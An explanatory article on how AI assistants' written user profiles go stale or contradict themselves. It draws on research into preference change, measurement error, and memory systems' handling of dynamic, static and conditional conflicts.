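# Outdated and contradictory entries in written user profiles

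## What is a written user profile, and how can it become wrong?

A written user profile is a plain-language description of one person that an AI system compiles from its conversations with that person and reads before it answers or predicts. Chatbots such as ChatGPT keep profiles so that people do not have to reintroduce themselves in every chat. Researchers also build them to predict how a particular person would rate a text or answer a survey question. Each entry in a profile states one fact about the person, one preference, or one rule for the system to follow.

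A chat history is long and messy, so the system keeps a profile instead of rereading every past conversation. *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* (Garimella) describes the history as a sprawl of code snippets, half-finished questions, recipes and jokes, and the profile as the small part that the system chose to keep. The profile is stored separately from the conversations, so deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete the entries drawn from it. The entries also do not update on their own when the person changes.

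### From conversation to prediction

At write time, the system reads conversations and adds, edits or removes profile entries. At read time, which may come minutes or years later, it loads the entries and uses them to answer a question or predict what the user would choose. An entry is stale if it was true at write time but is false at read time.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) cleanly separates writing a profile from using it, though it works from survey answers rather than conversations. A language model condenses a respondent's earlier answers into a profile of at most 1,500 words, with instructions to extract "stable behavioral patterns" rather than summarise individual answers. The program does this once for each respondent and each selection of past answers, then saves the profile and reuses it for every later prediction. This is sensible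 for a survey with a fixed cutoff year, but in an assistant that someone uses for years, the profile would not reflect any changes in the person after it was written.

To find out whether a profile predicts anything, one needs judgments by the person that did not go into it. These are held-out labels. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, split each person's ratings of texts and opinions at random into two parts. One model read the first part and wrote a prose profile of the person's values, and a second model used that profile to predict the ratings in the other part. They then compared three cases: the predicting model got no information about the person, the profile, or the original example ratings. With L as the average prediction loss on the held-out ratings (lower is better), the share of useful information that survives the writing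 step is

$$\text{share kept}=\frac{L_{\text{nothing}}-L_{\text{profile}}}{L_{\text{nothing}}-L_{\text{examples}}}$$

On the four large datasets, profiles written by the strongest model kept over 70%, so even one careful summary loses something. Because the split was random, the held-out ratings were no newer than the ratings used to write the profile. The figure therefore measures only the loss from writing the profile, not any loss from ageing.

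A written user profile can be a list of short facts, as ChatGPT's originally was. OpenAI has since moved to a prose summary that a background process rewrites, with sections on topics such as work, hobbies or travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. A profile can also be a set of rules. *Mem-PAL*, a 2025 design for a long-term dialogue assistant, summarizes a group of similar experiences as a one-sentence "principle" of what the user prefers.

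A personal "constitution" is a set of rules that a system derives from a person's choices instead of their statements. The name comes from Constitutional AI, which trains models with feedback based on written principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead derives principles from feedback. Its algorithm takes pairs of texts with a record of which one somebody preferred, and has a language model propose principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". It then merges near-duplicates, tests how well each principle reproduces the recorded choices, and keeps those that do so best.

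### What real entries look like

The closest look at real profiles is *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its 80 participants, regular ChatGPT users mostly in the United States and Europe, obtained their chat histories under European data protection law (the GDPR) and donated them. The histories of 65 participants contained profile entries, 2,050 in all, from 1,058 conversations.

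Users had asked for very few of these entries. Dash and colleagues searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" or "add to memory" and found them in 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT had written the other 96% without being asked. A keyword search will miss requests in unusual words, but two other counts were also low. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, allowed for typos and several languages, and classed 4.64% of 7,051 entries from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan as requested. Garimella put the share at 0.6% of 12,112 entries. Both samples have 766 users, who appear to be the same donors, so the two counts are hardly independent, and the gap between them shows how much the result depends on the method. Still, by any of the three counts, most people never asked for their profile and so have not proofread it.

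Of the 2,050 entries, 28% contained personal data in the legal sense, such as names or economic circumstances, and 7% contained the specially protected kind, most often about health. 52% described a state of mind, and nearly three quarters of those recorded a desire, such as one user's "strong desire to make meaningful changes in his life". About 65% of the entries in Garimella's sample contain nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style, such as that the user is building an app or wants bullet points. Some entries are not about anything the user said. Schneier on Security's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (2025) reproduces lines from one profile that give the user's average message length, subscription plan and percentage of "good interaction quality" messages.

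Dash and colleagues seem optimistic in concluding that ChatGPT favours lasting information. They class desires and intentions as durable, in contrast to passing emotions, but their own examples include two present-tense entries that may be out of date within a few weeks. One records that a user is preparing for a job interview, and the other that a user is exploring an idea of Schopenhauer's.

The study's summary also reports that 84% of the entries are grounded in what users wrote. This figure is based on the overlap in words between an entry and the user's whole history, which includes earlier entries. The overlap is 47% when an entry is compared only with the message that triggered it. In a second check, which is easier to interpret, the language model GPT-4o graded each entry against the history. It found 77% directly stated or paraphrased, 14% logically inferred, 5% weakly supported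 and 4% unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries came from uploaded files that the grader could not see. Both checks compare entries with the conversation. The study did not examine whether the entries were still true of the person by the time of the donation.

### Five faults that look alike

Take an invented user, Hanna, whose profile contains five entries when she opens a new chat in October 2026.

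| Write date | Entry | What Hanna had said | How it could become stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2025 | Hanna is allergic to peanuts. | She stated the allergy while asking for a cake recipe. | Only through a medical change, which is unlikely within a year |
| 17 February 2026 | Hanna cycles to work. | She asked which lights to buy for her commute. | A new job, a move, an injury, or a cold winter |
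| 9 March 2026 | Hanna is training for a marathon. | She asked for a training plan. | She runs the race or gives up; the entry has no end date |
| 21 April 2026 | Hanna likes blunt feedback. | She asked for harsh criticism of one cover letter. | Her taste shifts gradually, with no event to mark it |
| 14 May 2026 | Hanna is planning a trip to Lisbon in July. | She asked about hotels. | The calendar alone makes it stale by August |

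The Lisbon trip is a plan whose date has passed. This is the easiest fault to catch, since finding it takes only the text and the current date. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's announcement of its newer memory system, acknowledges that the older saved entries "go stale over time and eventually become incorrect or irrelevant". In its example of an update, an entry about going to Singapore in July is changed to say that the user went. But a past date doesn't show that a trip happened. If Hanna cancelled hers and never mentioned it, changing "is planning" to "went" would replace a stale entry with a false one.

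The entries about cycling, the marathon and the taste for bluntness can become outdated because Hanna herself has changed. The change may follow an event, such as a new job on the far side of town, or it may be so gradual that she might not notice it. The entry "cycles to work" doesn't show when it stopped being true.

Other entries were never true. Dash and colleagues give the example "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT wrote after somebody asked for bands like Nirvana. Another of their examples records a change of occupation to creative director of a sustainable fashion brand. The user had asked for a more interesting occupation for a named person, which seems more like work on a fictional character than a report of a real career change. Some research systems make this kind of error more likely. A prompt in *EpiPersona* (2026) has a model infer a "stable preference" from a single choice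 between two answers, though the model may also return nothing. Errors can also arise when a missing topic is treated as evidence. To avoid this, the rating prompt in *Value Faces* (2026), a study of how people present themselves in different relationships, requires a value that never came up in a conversation to be marked "No data" rather than as one the person rejects.

Health entries are hard to classify as either never true or outdated. Zaman and Hoque found temporary complaints recorded as lasting traits, such as a user who "experiences a persistent dry cough". They altered identifying details in their examples and don't report how often this happens. The cough was presumably real, but the system didn't record that it was temporary, so the entry becomes false as soon as the user recovers.

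Some entries are true in some contexts and wrong in others. The software developer Simon Willison, quoted in Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), likes pictures of dogs in pelican costumes but does not want that taste to affect his prompts when he is working. An entry recording it would be accurate and up to date. The mistake happens when the system reads the entry and applies it in the wrong setting. *Value Faces* avoids this problem by rating a person's values separately for each relationship, but this requires maintaining several profiles.

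Finally, a rewriting error occurs when the text changes but the person has not. Suppose the system tidies Hanna's profile by merging the cycling and the marathon into "Hanna is an endurance athlete", and later shortens this to "Hanna is an athlete". Each edit looks harmless, but the result overstates what she said and omits the race, which would have helped a reader judge when to doubt the entry. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Sorensen and colleagues measured how much information is lost in one round of summarising, not over repeated rounds, and a profile can lose information without becoming false. Dash and colleagues take the rise in word overlap from 47% to 84% as a sign that earlier entries may influence later ones. If so, the system is partly summarising its own summaries.

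The faults are hard to tell apart because they all produce the same symptom, an answer that does not suit the user. Suppose Hanna shares a short story in October, gets a savage review and is hurt. She may have stopped liking blunt feedback since April. She may never have liked it, except on that one cover letter. She may want it for job applications but not for fiction. Or the entry may once have read "likes blunt feedback on job applications" and lost its last three words in a rewrite. Giving less weight to old entries helps only if she has changed. In the other cases, it weakens an entry that should have been corrected or narrowed. It also weakens the entry about her peanut allergy, which is the oldest and the most important to keep.

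### Why a wrong rule is harder to see than a wrong fact

If Hanna's profile still lists her as living in Lisbon and the system suggests a restaurant there, she spots the mistake at once and knows which entry to fix. A wrong rule about feedback is harder to notice because it only makes the chatbot's reviews a little too harsh. No single review proves the rule false, and she may attribute the tone to the chatbot's manner or to the story itself.

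Part of the trouble is that a rule does not determine an answer by itself. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a list of principles leaves open when each one applies and which wins when two conflict, so whatever applies the list has to decide. They held the principles fixed and compared two ways of applying them: a language model that read the whole list, and a simple majority vote among the principles. The two methods picked the same text in 73.4% of comparisons, where random choice would give about half. The choice of model also mattered, since two different models applying the same principle to the same pair of texts agreed 73.0% of the time, compared with 80.5% for a model and itself. Rewriting the principles to be clearer raised the agreement between the model and the majority vote to 78.4%, but more than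 a fifth of the decisions still depended on something outside the text.

So whether a prediction is right or wrong does not show whether the rule behind it is correct. Clifford and colleagues found that constitutions with quite different content can reproduce a person's choices about equally well, and Findeis and colleagues call their own constitutions a "lossy", non-unique compression. A model may also fail to follow the rule. When Findeis and colleagues reversed the recorded preferences in one dataset and derived constitutions from them, GPT-4o could follow these constitutions, but the older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same text. These experiments mostly used choices pooled from many people, and none used an ageing profile, so applying them to Hanna requires a modest inference.

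Asking her to read the profile may not show whether it is right either, because general descriptions are easy to agree with. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), 20 people saw profiles of their communication style that an AI system had inferred, and they generally found them meaningful and insightful. Yet the profiles showed only modest agreement with the participants' own answers to a 92-item questionnaire, with a weighted kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The questionnaire answers may not be accurate either. Some participants who thought of themselves as unstructured accepted the label "structured" once they saw the evidence, because they do polish their messages before sending them. If people can both accept wrong descriptions of themselves and hold wrong views of themselves, their approval is weak evidence that a rule in the profile still holds.

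Rules also tend to persist once written. *Mem-PAL* (2025) revises its principles with a prompt that tells the model to keep the old wording "unchanged unless necessary", meaning unless new experiences conflict with it or it plainly omits something. The prompt also requires the principle to abstract from the specific experiences behind it. This keeps the profile compact but removes the cover letter of 21 April, which would have shown Hanna, or the system, how little evidence supported the rule.

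## How much do people change, and how quickly?

How fast a profile goes out of date depends on how fast the person changes, and measuring that requires asking the same people repeatedly. Psychologists have done this for decades, but mostly for broad traits such as extraversion, which are much less specific than profile entries such as "likes blunt feedback". In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tracked everyday preferences, which are closer to what a profile contains. They followed 160 people for 13 weeks to get realistic rates of change for a test of language models, and released all 83,024 ratings.

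### Thirteen weeks of everyday preferences

The participants completed seven surveys, about two weeks apart. Each time they rated the same 52 preferences on a seven-point scale. Of these, 24 concerned concrete matters such as food, exercise and daily rhythms, and 28 concerned things like risk, planning and work style.

At each survey, participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, and named and rated six of their preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the six preferences again. Li and colleagues counted an experience as changing the person's preferences if two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. Of the 470 experiences that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this standard (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%).

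The result depends heavily on how large a move has to be before it counts.

| Smallest move counted | Events with two to five such moves | Average size of those moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 1.57 points |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 2.60 points |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 3.64 points |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 4.45 points |

A three-point threshold is sensible for profiles, since a move from 5 to 6 would rarely make an entry false. But the scale has no natural boundary between a small fluctuation and a change of mind. With a two-point threshold, almost half of new experiences would count as changing a person.

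The rate is lower for any single preference. About 82 events met the three-point standard, with an average of 2.61 large moves each. That is roughly 215 of 2,820 ratings, or 8%. The full share is higher because this count excludes events after which only one rating, or all six, moved that far.

Multiplying these figures by 26 would not give a reliable yearly rate. The participants chose the six preferences because they thought the event might affect them, so their other preferences probably changed less. On the other hand, an event planned for the next two weeks is usually smaller than a divorce or a new career, which might change preferences more. The participants were also an unusual group, since nearly all were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Some of the changes may also have reversed later. Participants kept rating the same preferences in later surveys, so the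 released data could show how many changes lasted, but Li and colleagues report only the first two weeks.

A bigger problem is that the study gives no rate of change for people who had no event. It left delayed and cancelled events out of the estimate, although these would make a natural comparison group. If ratings changed as often after a cancelled trip as after a completed one, the trip was not the cause. The 17.5% is therefore how often answers changed around the time of an event, including some that would have changed anyway.

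### Different answers from an unchanged person

People often answer the same question differently on different days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed 52 people who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features varied to make the repetition harder to notice. They defined stability as the share of times a person made their more frequent choice on a question, so 50% means an even split between the two patients and 100% means the same choice every time.

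Answers were at least 99% stable on three questions with an obvious answer, and 86% to 88% stable on three that divided the participants. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six. The patients in the questions had not changed, and two weeks is a short time for people to change their moral views.

Close choices seem to explain the wavering better than haste does. On one of the divisive questions, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, scored both patients with those weights, and found that answers were less stable where the two scores were closer. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. Depending on the question,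 people departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the question involved more trade-offs.

To separate real change from this kind of wavering, write a person's ratings on two dates as $X_1=T_1+e_1$ and $X_2=T_2+e_2$, where $T$ is the person's real attitude and $e$ is the error in the answer. Assume that the errors are independent of each other and of the attitudes, and that their variance $\sigma_e^2$ is the same on both dates. Then, across a group of people,

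$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(X_2-X_1)}_{\text{observed change}}=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(T_2-T_1)}_{\text{true change}}+\underbrace{2\sigma_e^2}_{\text{measurement error}}$$

The error term appears twice because both ratings contain error.

Suppose 200 people rate their liking for blunt feedback in April and again in October, and the differences between their two ratings have a variance of 2.25, or a standard deviation of 1.5 points. To estimate measurement error, the same people also give two ratings a few days apart, when hardly anybody can have changed. If those differences have a variance of 1.44, error makes up 64% of the observed variance. True change makes up the other 36%, which is a variance of 2.25 − 1.44 = 0.81, or a standard deviation of 0.9 points. If the group's average did not move, the best estimate for somebody whose rating fell by two points is a real fall of 0.36 × 2, or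 about 0.7 points.

If the interval between measurements is too short, people remember their earlier answers and the error looks smaller than it is. If the interval is too long, the error estimate includes real change.

Li and colleagues did not publish a short-interval estimate of this kind, but their thresholds allow a rough check. Normally distributed errors, independent and equally large for everybody, would produce the 17.5% on their own if ratings varied around each person's real attitude with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. But errors of that size would also produce two to five moves of at least two points after about 70% of events. The observed figure is 45.7%, so uniform error doesn't fit. The large moves are concentrated in some events, which could mean that those events really changed people, that a few participants rated carelessly, or that a bad mood lowered several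 ratings at once.

Profiles often contain rules that a system inferred from a person's answers, and this inference is a further source of error. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each session of each person and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person, trained on sessions days apart, gave the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs. For a simulated participant who always followed one fixed list of rules, the figure was still only 88.6%. More than half of the apparent inconsistency (11.4 points out of 20.4) would therefore have appeared even if the person were perfectly consistent, because 60 choices are too few to determine a rule. This split is approximate, since real people's rules may be harder to learn than the simulated one.

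If a system wrote a new profile of Hanna each month from that month's conversations, the profiles would differ even if she stayed the same. Comparing successive profiles is therefore a poor way to detect drift unless one knows how much two profiles from the same month would differ.

### Preferences that people form when asked

The formula assumes that a person has a real attitude and that their answer misses it by some amount. For some questions, they may not have one. Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference as they answer, instead of reporting one they already have. Hanna may have no general opinion of blunt feedback. If somebody asks her, she might think of the cover letter one day and the short story another, and answer accordingly. Neither answer would be a mistake, and the difference would not show that she had changed.

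If someone has a settled attitude, asking about it often enough averages out the errors in their answers. But Hanna builds her answers on the spot, so their average depends on which situations the questions brought to mind. For her, "likes blunt feedback on job applications" could be a good entry even if no general version would be.

Keswani and colleagues estimated how many patient features each person relied on in each session. Among people whose answers were relatively stable, the number tended to shrink over time. Construction might explain this if people were working out what they cared about, in which case their later answers are the better guide. But they may instead have been tired and looked only at the features that mattered most to them, in which case the earlier answers are better. The researchers could not tell from the choices alone which explanation was right, and conclude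 that one also needs people's reasons.

Other participants changed both their answers and the weights behind them from session to session. In three of four tests, a model trained on one session from this group made more errors the further ahead it had to predict. One type of model also had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable group. This is some of the most direct evidence that a description of a person loses accuracy within days. The group's size, 153 of the 404 participants, depends partly on the researchers' decision to divide people at the median, so it does not show how common such people are.

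### Moods and situations

Answers also vary because people behave differently in different situations. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, tried to measure how much. They sampled 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people, three posts each from different communities, and had a language model estimate 26 traits, values and attitudes of the author from each post. They treat each score as a sum,

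$$\psi_{u,c}=\tau_u+\sigma_{u,c}+\epsilon_{u,c}$$

where $\tau_u$ is the stable level of user $u$, $\sigma_{u,c}$ is the person's state in context $c$, and $\epsilon_{u,c}$ is error. The share of the variance that comes from stable differences between people is the intraclass correlation:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tau)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tau)+\mathrm{Var}(\sigma)+\mathrm{Var}(\epsilon)}$$

Stable differences between people accounted for 26% of the variation in what they expressed with one method of reading their posts, and 28% with another. Harry and colleagues attribute the rest to passing states, and conclude that context shapes what people express two to three times as much as stable differences do.

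That seems too strong, because the remainder includes error as well as state. *Personas Are Not People* (2026), which builds on the same psychological theory, points out that the figure comes "without removing measurement noise". Harry and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that noise would not give such similar results for 26 dimensions and two methods. But similar results are what one would expect if all the scores contain about the same amount of error.

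The error also seems to be large. One method matches words against emotion dictionaries, and the other has GPT-4o look for psychological patterns. When both scored the same trait in the same posts, their scores correlated at only 0.06 on average. Harry and colleagues attribute this to different calibration, but a correlation doesn't change when one method simply scores everybody higher or spreads the scores more widely. Their better argument is that the differences between contexts make psychological sense, which suggests that at least some of the variation is real.

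People can also behave differently in different situations without changing. Whole Trait Theory, which *Personas Are Not People* draws on, describes a trait as a spread of states around a stable level. Harry and colleagues give the example of a student, John, who writes one panicked email to his professor and one confident one. He could alternate like this for twenty years. The entry "John is anxious", written after the panicked email, might be wrong within days, while "John gets anxious when he is stuck on his work" might hold for decades. A system that sees only one email has little basis for choosing between these entries.

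### Do people see their own changes coming?

A system that cannot tell a lasting preference from a passing one might ask the user how long the preference will hold. *The end of history illusion*, by Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, suggests that people are bad at predicting this. They asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personality, values and preferences had changed in the past decade, how much they would change in the next, or both. At every age, people reported a lot of past change but expected relatively little in the future.

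The finding has drawn two good objections. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, pointed out that participants reported past changes from memory. If people exaggerate how different they used to be, their forecasts could be right and there would still be a gap between reported and predicted change. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, as the writer David Berreby reports, objected that someone who predicts no change in each of several tastes may still expect some of them to change. If a person has five tastes, each with a 30% chance of changing within ten years, "it will stay the same" is the best guess for each one, yet the chance that at least one changes is $1-0.7^5$, or 83%. According to Berreby, only one of the studies, on personality, asked about past and future change in the same terms.

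The HorizonBench data could settle part of this. Participants predicted their own ratings for each remaining survey, up to 12 weeks ahead, and later gave the actual ratings, so nobody had to rely on memory. Li and colleagues note that these forecasts allow a test of projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones, but they do not report how accurate the forecasts were. Any such test will have to allow for measurement error here too. Later ratings vary partly at random, and no one can forecast that variation, so even a person with perfect self-knowledge would appear to have predicted too little change.

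### Which kinds of entry last

The longest records concern broad personality traits. Lucas and Donnellan (2011), in *Personality Development Across the Life Span*, analysed data from 20,434 Germans who completed a short personality questionnaire twice, four years apart. In every age group, people largely kept their position relative to others. For example, those who were more extraverted than most tended to stay that way. A 2019 analysis of 12 years of data from a large German survey, published on the psychology blog Replication Index, found that personality ratings were highly stable, with no consistent trend in the average of any of the five main traits.

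Specht, Egloff and Schmukle (2011), in *Stability and Change of Personality Across the Life Course*, put more weight on change. In a sample of 14,718 Germans, they found that personality changes throughout life, especially in young and old age, and they attribute part of this to social demands and experiences. The two views can be reconciled, because a small average shift can be clear in a sample of that size and still be too small to make an entry about one person wrong. Replication Index also notes that researchers have struggled to find what predicts personality change, even in large samples. A system that learned of Hanna's new job would therefore have good reason to doubt that she still cycles to work, but little reason to revise a description of her as outgoing.

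Traits probably look more durable than they would if psychologists measured them as casually as chatbots record preferences. A trait score averages the answers to several questions, and averaging $k$ answers with independent errors divides the error variance by $k$. In the feedback example above, the error variance was 0.72 for a single rating and would be 0.18 for an average of four. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) offers a small illustration, in which 80 people answered a questionnaire on decision-making styles twice, at least a month apart. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.56 to 0.73 with four questions per style and 0.54 to 0.67 with three. An entry that ChatGPT wrote after a single remark is like a questionnaire with one question, so it can turn out wrong sooner than a trait score even if the underlying preference is just as stable.

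Profiles also don't consist mostly of entries about broad traits, as the many desires recorded in Dash and colleagues' sample show. How long a desire or everyday preference lasts may depend more on how strongly the person holds it than on what it is about. The kidney studies suggest this, since people often reversed close judgments but hardly ever reversed clear ones. An entry saying that Hanna refuses to eat meat on principle should therefore outlast one saying that she mildly prefers Thai food to Italian. But this extrapolates a long way from two weeks of moral choices, and a profile entry seldom shows how strong the preference was.

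Whether concrete tastes change faster than values is an open question. Li and colleagues measured both and list comparing them as one use of their data, but they have not published that comparison.

These studies contain almost no evidence about how long facts and plans stay true. Psychological questionnaires do not measure how soon people stop cycling to work, and none of the researchers took entries from a real profile and asked the person months later which ones still held. It is common sense that a peanut allergy lasts and a July trip to Lisbon is soon over, but for most entries in between, there are no measurements of how long they stay true.

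## Why do conflicting entries pile up?

Suppose Hanna starts a job on the far side of town and mentions it to the chatbot. The entry "Hanna cycles to work" is now probably out of date, and this time the system has evidence of that. But it can easily add the new job as a separate entry and leave the old one unchanged. The two entries then contradict each other, in that the system cannot rely on both for the same decision, such as how to plan her commute. Each further change in her life can add another contradiction.

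### How a remark becomes an entry

Memory systems, the programs that maintain a profile or a larger store of entries for an assistant, usually make updates in three steps. They extract a statement from the conversation, look up existing entries that resemble it, and have a language model decide whether to add, edit or delete an entry. A contradiction can get through at each step.

Say Hanna writes that her new office is 40 km away and that she needs podcasts for the train. A system might extract that she likes podcasts, that she has a new office, that she commutes by train, or nothing at all. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide to building such systems, treats this choice as a filter. The system keeps an observation $e$ only if its importance exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

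$$\text{Write}(e)=\mathbf{1}[\text{importance}(e)>\tau]$$

The expression equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A language model can supply the importance score by rating the observation from 1 to 10. A request for podcasts would probably rate low, even though it may be the only sign that Hanna has stopped cycling. The filter scores the request by itself, but the request matters mostly because of what it implies about another entry. If the request fails the filter, the system never checks it for contradictions.

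For the lookup, the system converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) describes a system that retrieves a fixed number of the most similar entries, for example three. *FadeMem* (2026) instead retrieves every entry whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Both methods should connect "takes the train to work" with "cycles to work". They are less likely to connect "has a new office 40 km away" with "cycles to work", because the text about the office may be more similar to the entries about her job applications.

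With a limit of three, new contradictions also become more likely as a profile accumulates related entries. If five entries concern Hanna's commute, the lookup returns at most three, and at least two go unchecked. Near-duplicates cause the same problem. A system that recorded her cycling twice, once as a habit and once as an interest in bike lights, may correct one entry and miss the other.

At the decision step, the outcome depends largely on the model's instructions. In *From Lossy to Verified*, the model skips facts that existing entries already imply, merges facts that add detail to a vague entry, and adds facts that describe a distinct event. The new office best fits the last category, so the model would add it. The editing prompt in *AMA* (2026) allows changes only to entries about the same entity or event as the user's new message. An office and a bicycle are different entities, so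 a model that follows this prompt literally can't change the cycling entry. *AIM* (2026) permits an update only if the new information "directly contradicts or builds upon" an existing entry.

These restrictions are sensible, since a model that could delete entries freely might remove the peanut allergy after a misleading remark about dinner. But they also make entries much easier to add than to remove. Both *AMA* and *AIM* allow deletion only when the user explicitly asks for it, which people are unlikely to do for entries that the system wrote unasked.

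### Where most contradictions get through

In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured how often the lookup and the decision fail. They tested memory systems on implicit conflicts, in which a later remark makes an earlier entry false without explicitly contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. They examined LightMem's write step more closely because it was the strongest existing system they tested. When the new evidence arrived, LightMem looked up three entries, which included the old evidence in 60.5% of cases. It marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

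The steps happen one after another, so their success rates multiply:

$$P(\text{flagged})=P(\text{extracted})\times P(\text{found}\mid\text{extracted})\times P(\text{flagged}\mid\text{found})$$

Even if extraction never fails, the lookup finds the old entry 60.5% of the time and the decision step then catches the contradiction 3.3% of the time, so only about 2% of contradictions are caught. A perfect lookup would raise that to only 3.3%, while a perfect decision step with the same lookup would raise it to 60.5%. Most of the contradictions therefore got through after the lookup had already found the old entry.

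A likely reason is that the two statements are literally compatible, since a person can enjoy cycling to work and have a broken leg. The injury affects whether the person can cycle this month, but the model has to infer that. In *FadeMem*, a model must label each pair of entries as compatible, contradictory, or one more general than the other. If it labels the cycling and the broken leg compatible, both entries stay.

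The 3.3% would probably be higher for remarks like "I no longer cycle", which Chao and colleagues deliberately excluded. They also ran LightMem on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a newer model might do better. But the weak model is only part of the explanation, because their own prototype did far better on the same test with the same model. The prototype searches for entries that the new remark could affect indirectly and has the model check each one.

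### Why the newest entry should not always win

When two entries conflict, keeping the newer one is right only if the person has changed. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes dynamic, static and conditional conflicts.

| Kind of conflict | What happened | Example for Hanna | Effect of "newest wins" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | A true later change | She cycled to work and now takes the train. | Correct |
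| Static | A false later contradiction | She is allergic to peanuts, but the system records that she eats them after she asks for a recipe for a guest. | Replaces a true entry with a false one |
| Conditional | Both entries are true under different conditions | She wants blunt feedback on job applications and gentle feedback on fiction. | Loses one of two true entries |

*FadeMem* uses a gradual version of "newest wins". If its model labels a new entry and an old one contradictory, the strength $v$ of the old entry falls according to

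$$v_{\text{old}}\leftarrow v_{\text{old}}\cdot\exp\left(-\rho\cdot\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{t_{\text{new}}-t_{\text{old}}}{W},0,1\right)\right)$$

Here $t$ is the time of writing, $W$ is a window in days, and $\rho$ sets how strong the effect can become. The clip function keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. For example, with $\rho=2$ and $W=30$, if a new entry contradicts an old one on the same day, the old one keeps its full strength, so the contradiction remains unresolved. After 15 days, the old entry keeps 37% of its strength, and after 30 days or more it keeps 14%.

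This is reasonable when the change is real, because an older entry has had more time to become stale. But it also means that a false contradiction does the most damage to the entries that have held the longest. The entry for Hanna's allergy dates from November 2025, so one mistaken entry in October 2026 would reduce it to 14%.

Conditional conflicts are just as easy to mishandle. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) lets a model keep notes on the feedback it receives and replace a note when later feedback contradicts it. In one example, the model replaces "avoid experimental language" with "embrace lexical anarchy". If the two pieces of feedback concerned different kinds of writing, the model has lost a note that was still correct. The same thing could happen to Hanna after the harsh review of her short story. A note to be gentle would replace the note to be blunt, and she would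 get useless praise for her next cover letter.

### How six memory systems handle the three kinds

Tao and colleagues simulated 12 users to test how memory systems handle each kind of conflict, with an average of 52 conversations and 124 questions per user. The conversations run from January 2022 to December 2025 and contain about 204,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per user. A language model wrote the users' biographies and conversations, and human experts checked that the conversations sounded natural and contained the required facts.

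For a true change, the program altered one or two of the user's circumstances at a time, such as job, health or home. It ruled out implausible sequences, such as immediate reversals without a good reason. For a false contradiction, it had the user mention a fixed fact, such as a birthplace, and then give a different one at least ten conversations later. For a conditional conflict, it spread preferences with different conditions, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening, over several conversations. Between the conflicting statements, it also planted similar facts about other people in the user's life. The question came directly after the conversation that completed the conflict.

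The table gives the share of questions that each system answered correctly.

| System | True change | False contradiction | Different conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 36% | 26% | 71% |
| LangMem | 50% | 19% | 16% |
| Letta | 40% | 22% | 84% |
| MemOS | 38% | 44% | 84% |
| Mem0 | 12% | 19% | 77% |
| Memobase | 41% | 42% | 24% |

LangMem comes closest to the results expected from "newest wins", with the best score on true changes and poor scores on the other two kinds of conflict. Mem0 has nearly the opposite profile, with 77% on conditions and 12% on changes. No system correctly answered more than half of the questions about changes, even though most designs are meant to handle this kind of conflict.

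Some of the losses seem to occur at write time. When Tao and colleagues varied the number of entries Memobase retrieved for conditional questions from two to five, the share of questions for which it found the supporting entry didn't change. If the condition had been stored but ranked a little too low, retrieving more entries should have found it at least sometimes. Memobase probably kept the preference and dropped the condition, or never stored the condition in a usable form. LangMem seems to have a different problem with true changes. The right entry was among its top three results for 78% of these questions, yet it answered only 50% correctly, so the model sometimes failed to use the new value even when it had been retrieved.

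A correct answer doesn't show that a system noticed the conflict either. When Tao and colleagues tested this directly, the best system recognised a false contradiction in 25% of cases. Memobase gave the true value in 42% of cases but recognised the contradiction in only 7%. Perhaps it had never recorded the false value, which would have kept its profile correct by luck.

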